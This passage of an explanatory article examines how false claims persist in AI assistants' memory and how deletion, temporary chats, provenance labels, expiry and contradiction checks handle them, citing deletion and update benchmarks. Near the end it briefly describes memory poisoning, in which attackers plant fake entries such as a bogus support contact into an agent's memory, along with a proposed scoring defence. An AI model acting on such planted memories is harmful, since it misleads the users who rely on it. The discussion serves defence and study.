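|---|---|---|
| Saved memory | Edit or delete it | The chats that mention the claim, and a log of the deleted entry for up to 30 days |
| Past chat | Delete the whole chat | Any saved memory or separately saved file that came from it |
| Memory summary | Correct it, or delete everything it shows and turn memory off | The chats behind the summary |
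| Connected app, such as Gmail | Disconnect it | Chats that already used its content |

Deleting the October chat also permanently removes the help he got with his invoice. The chat disappears from his account at once. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the company then schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless it has already separated the chat from his identity or must keep it longer for security or legal reasons. Archiving the chat is not enough, because OpenAI tells users to clear archived chats too.

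The 30-day periods matter more for his privacy than for his tax plan. Once he deletes a saved memory, ChatGPT no longer uses it for personalisation, and OpenAI keeps the log only for safety and debugging. It is less clear how long a claim stays in a summary. If he switches off ChatGPT's use of his chat history, OpenAI schedules what ChatGPT remembered from past chats for deletion within 30 days. OpenAI gives no time limit for removing the claim from the summary if he deletes only the October chat, and says only that deletions and updates may not take effect immediately. He should therefore correct the summary himself.

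If he clears the summary and turns memory off but keeps the chats, ChatGPT may create the same note again when he turns memory back on. He can prevent this by deleting the chats first. He could also tell ChatGPT that he misread a headline and that the deadline is still 31 January, since retractions worked well in Writer's experiment.

### What a temporary chat avoids

A temporary chat stays out of the chat history and adds nothing to memory, but it can still use the false claim if ChatGPT has access to existing memories. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* describes two settings. With "Personalized", ChatGPT can use existing memories, so it might still plan around February. With "Unpersonalized", it uses no memories, custom instructions or plugins. The user chooses a setting before sending the first message and cannot change it afterwards.

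This makes some older advice out of date. When OpenAI announced the memory feature in 2024, temporary chats did not use memory at all. Saving a temporary chat turns it into a regular chat, which ChatGPT may use to personalise later replies.

To test for a false memory, the translator could ask for his weekly plan in an unpersonalised chat and again in a regular one. If only the regular chat's plan takes the end of February into account, memory is the likely reason, though he should repeat the test because answers vary. An unpersonalised chat would also give someone in Allan Brooks's position a fresh start, except that OpenAI may use limited information from earlier conversations for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

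### Why deleted information comes back

Other assistants have different controls, but they can also retain a claim after a user corrects or deletes it. After a user corrects one of Claude's memory files, its chat search may still find the old claim. Gemini lets users delete a single prompt, which ChatGPT does not. When Ohrimenko deleted the messages that mentioned Paris from a Gemini chat, the remaining replies still revealed that the user lived there. She also removed a fact from Copilot's saved memories and asked it to forget the fact, but Copilot later used it again because it was still in the chat history. ChatGPT also repeated a fact after she had asked it to forget it. These are single examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

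Ohrimenko measured deletion in a separate experiment, published in September 2026, with two small OpenAI models. In one part, each of 100 invented people told the model ten facts about themselves and then asked it to remove one. She asked about that fact before and after the request, and a language model judged the answers. She compared three setups. The first had no memory, and the second kept the whole conversation and told the model to remove things on request. The third, DeLLM, uses her graph of message dependencies to delete every reply derived from a deleted message.

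The table shows how often the model answered correctly about the fact the user wanted removed. Lower figures after the request are better.

| Setup | GPT-4.1 nano, before | After | GPT-5 nano, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 1% | 1% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Ordinary memory | 100% | 96% | 100% | 98.5% |
| DeLLM | 100% | 2.5% | 100% | 2.5% |

Asking the model to forget therefore had almost no effect. In a second test, which used facts about fictitious authors, GPT-5 nano's accuracy on the facts it was supposed to forget rose from 89% to 95%. Ohrimenko suggests that the deletion request repeated the fact and placed it closer to the later question. A user who writes "Forget that the deadline is 28 February" may do the same, at least if the system keeps the request in the model's input.

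Searching for similar text and deleting the matches is simpler, but it doesn't work well either. If the translator searched for "28 February", he might miss a reply that tells him to spend the first three weeks of February collecting receipts. A looser search would find that reply along with unrelated ones. In a test with 20 of the invented people, a loose similarity threshold reduced correct answers about the unwanted facts to 9%, but it also reduced correct answers about the facts meant to be kept from 100% to 86%. Matching DeLLM's deletion rate required a threshold so loose that only 25.8% of answers about the facts meant to be kept were still correct.

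Summaries make the problem harder. A summary depends on every message that went into it, and so does any reply that uses the summary. Under DeLLM's strict rule, deleting one sentence from October could remove most of what the assistant has written since. Ohrimenko proposes rebuilding the summary from the remaining messages, and including summaries in the model's input only when they are relevant. Her experiments did not test this.

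To keep deletions small, DeLLM gives the model at most five related past messages for each question, which lowers accuracy. On a set of questions about older conversations, GPT-4.1 nano scored 79% with DeLLM and 84% with the full history, while GPT-5 nano scored 69% and 76%. DeLLM also doesn't record links between the user's own messages. If someone deletes "I live in Paris", the system has no record connecting it to their remark about running along the Seine.

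### How often a correction reaches memory

Telling the assistant about a mistake is easier than searching through menus, but it only works if the memory system records the correction. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well memory systems handle new information that replaces old. It used long histories written for 20 invented users whose jobs, health, relationships and tastes changed over 10 to 20 years. One user, whose health had improved to "good", later reported that it was "poor".

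The researchers gave about 30,000 exchanges, one session at a time, to five memory products, one of them in two versions. They checked whether each system had extracted the right entries and made the necessary updates, and whether GPT-4o could answer questions from its memories. GPT-4o also scored the results.

| System | Expected entries extracted | Updates made correctly | Updates missed | Questions answered correctly |
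|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74.1% | 62.1% | 37.5% | 67.2% |
| Zep | Not measured | 47.3% | 52.3% | 55.5% |
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 25.5% | 74.0% | 53.0% |
| Mem0, graph version | 43.3% | 24.5% | 75.2% | 54.7% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 16.4% | 82.5% | 54.1% |
| Memobase | 14.6% | 5.2% | 94.3% | 35.3% |

When the researchers padded the histories with unrelated questions about facts and mathematics, Mem0 missed 98.5% of the updates.

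A system can miss an update because it never stored the original statement and so has nothing to update. Chen and colleagues attribute most of the misses to this failure of extraction. For the translator, such a miss would be harmless, since no false entry would exist.

The table allows a rough estimate of how often a system replaced an old entry that it did have, which is the more relevant figure. This assumes that each system stored the statements that later needed updating as often as it stored the others, and could update only what it had stored. Mem0 would then have had an old entry in 42.9% of cases and replaced it in 25.5% of cases, or about 59% of the old entries it had. The same calculation gives 84% for MemOS, 39% for Supermemory and 36% for Memobase. By this estimate, the systems left between about a sixth and nearly two thirds of their old entries uncorrected.

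MemOS did best partly because it stored so much, but this also let in more errors. The test conversations included false details that the assistant mentioned and the user did not confirm. MemOS stored 55% of them and Memobase only 19%. Several of the researchers also helped develop MemOS, so an independent replication would be useful. Every update in the test reported a change in the user's life, and a retraction such as "I was wrong about the deadline" might be easier or harder to process.

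### What users know about their stored memories

Many people would not look for a false entry. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China, aged 19 to 27 and mostly students, about memory in AI assistants, with ChatGPT as the main example. (In RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, software looks up stored text and adds it to the model's input.)

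Some participants thought that an assistant's memory lasted for only one conversation, so they would have no reason to check for old entries. If they started a new chat to get rid of a mistake, the memory store could bring it back. Others believed that their chats became part of the model's training data, which could make a correction seem impossible. A third group correctly thought that the system extracts or summarises important points. Many admitted that they didn't know how memory worked, and one participant who did AI research had never used the feature.

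One participant had turned memory on but had never opened the page for managing it. Another knew how to delete a memory but doubted that this removed it from the company's database. That doubt is partly justified, because OpenAI can keep a deleted memory in its logs for up to 30 days, although a logged copy is different from a memory that ChatGPT still uses.

Some participants had already run into problems. One said an assistant kept changing their code to fit their first requirement, until they gave up and started again in a new environment. Participants wanted ways to notice and fix such errors, including a warning before a memory was updated, a notice of which memory the update had replaced, and deletion after a set time. One complained that ChatGPT showed what it had saved but not which memory it was using. The "Sources" label now partly shows this. Eighteen interviews are too few to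 show how common these views are, and older or less educated users may understand even less.

### Provenance labels and user confirmation

Zhang and colleagues suggest that every entry should show where it came from. This information takes little space to store. In Ohrimenko's system, each reply needs only a few message numbers.

But a false claim can stay in memory indefinitely even when its label is accurate. The product needs a rule that uses the label to trigger a check. For example, if a user's remark is the only source for a public deadline, the assistant could look the deadline up before making a plan. This makes the answer slower, and many of the searches only confirm what the user said.

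Under Zhang and colleagues' "review and commit" proposal, the user approves, edits or rejects a new memory before it is saved. This would have given Rehberger's imaginary victim a chance to reject the entry about being 102 years old. It would not have helped the translator in October, because he believed what he had said and would have approved the memory.

Asking users to approve each proposed memory could also mean a lot of work for them. Zhang and colleagues warn that more control can increase mental effort and "privacy fatigue". The HaluMem conversations contain about 11 facts worth remembering per session, but MemOS extracted about 52 entries. Few people would read 52 proposed memories after an ordinary chat, and many would soon approve everything. An entry approved this way may be worse than an unchecked one, because it is now labelled as confirmed by the user.

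A product could reduce the work by asking only about risky entries. In August 2026 the security company Forcepoint published a proposal for defending AI agents against memory poisoning. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reported on it, and Red Sky Alliance's *MINJA* reproduces part of that report. The proposal includes scoring memories and giving more weight to anything about payment instructions, banking details, VPN settings or security contacts, whatever its source. These categories fit the false entries Forcepoint expects attackers to plant, such as a fake support contact. The scoring would probably miss the translator's deadline, which falls into none of them.

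Forcepoint sells security products, so others should test the scheme before anyone relies on it. A fair test would count the false entries the scheme stopped and the true ones it delayed, such as a record that a user has changed banks. The report reproduced by Red Sky Alliance says that scoring makes poisoning harder but does not change how an agent treats a false memory that gets through. It also cites Agent Security Bench, a set of tests for AI agents, as evidence that current defences perform poorly.

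### Expiry dates and contradiction checks

ChatGPT keeps saved memories until the user deletes them, according to OpenAI. An expiry date would remove an old claim even if nobody had noticed it was false, but a fixed period would be a crude solution. With a 90-day limit, the entry of 12 October would expire on 10 January, so it could still spoil a plan the translator requested on 4 January, but not one he requested a week later. The same limit would also delete a record of a nut allergy that the user mentioned once and expects the assistant to remember for life.

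Expiry would work better if it depended on the kind of claim. An entry for a tax deadline could expire at the end of the tax year, and one for an allergy could stay until the user changed it. The product would have to classify each entry correctly and recheck some of them before they expired. Asking the user each time would add to the user's fatigue.

OpenAI's newer system rewrites memories as time passes. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, "long-term accuracy" in OpenAI's own tests rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026. This score appears to measure whether memories stay current, in which case about a quarter of the 2026 results were still wrong.

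A product could also hold back a new entry that contradicts an older one. ChatGPT's older list could contain contradictory memories, according to a statement about the June 2026 update quoted by Thurrott. A contradiction check would have flagged the translator's October remark if his memory store already recorded that he files by 31 January, but not if it contained nothing about the deadline.

The drawback is that correct updates also contradict older entries. In HaluMem, 3,122 of the 14,948 facts worth remembering were correct updates, so a strict check could wrongly hold back up to about a fifth of the facts. A user who had moved house might keep getting recommendations for restaurants near their old flat until they dealt with the warning.

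A strict check would also favour whichever claim came first. By January, the false deadline is the old entry and the translator's correction is the new one, so the check would hold back the correction. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the assistant point out the conflict and ask the user which version is right. With the letter, the translator could answer correctly, but in October he would have wrongly chosen February. For a public rule, the assistant should therefore also check the official source.
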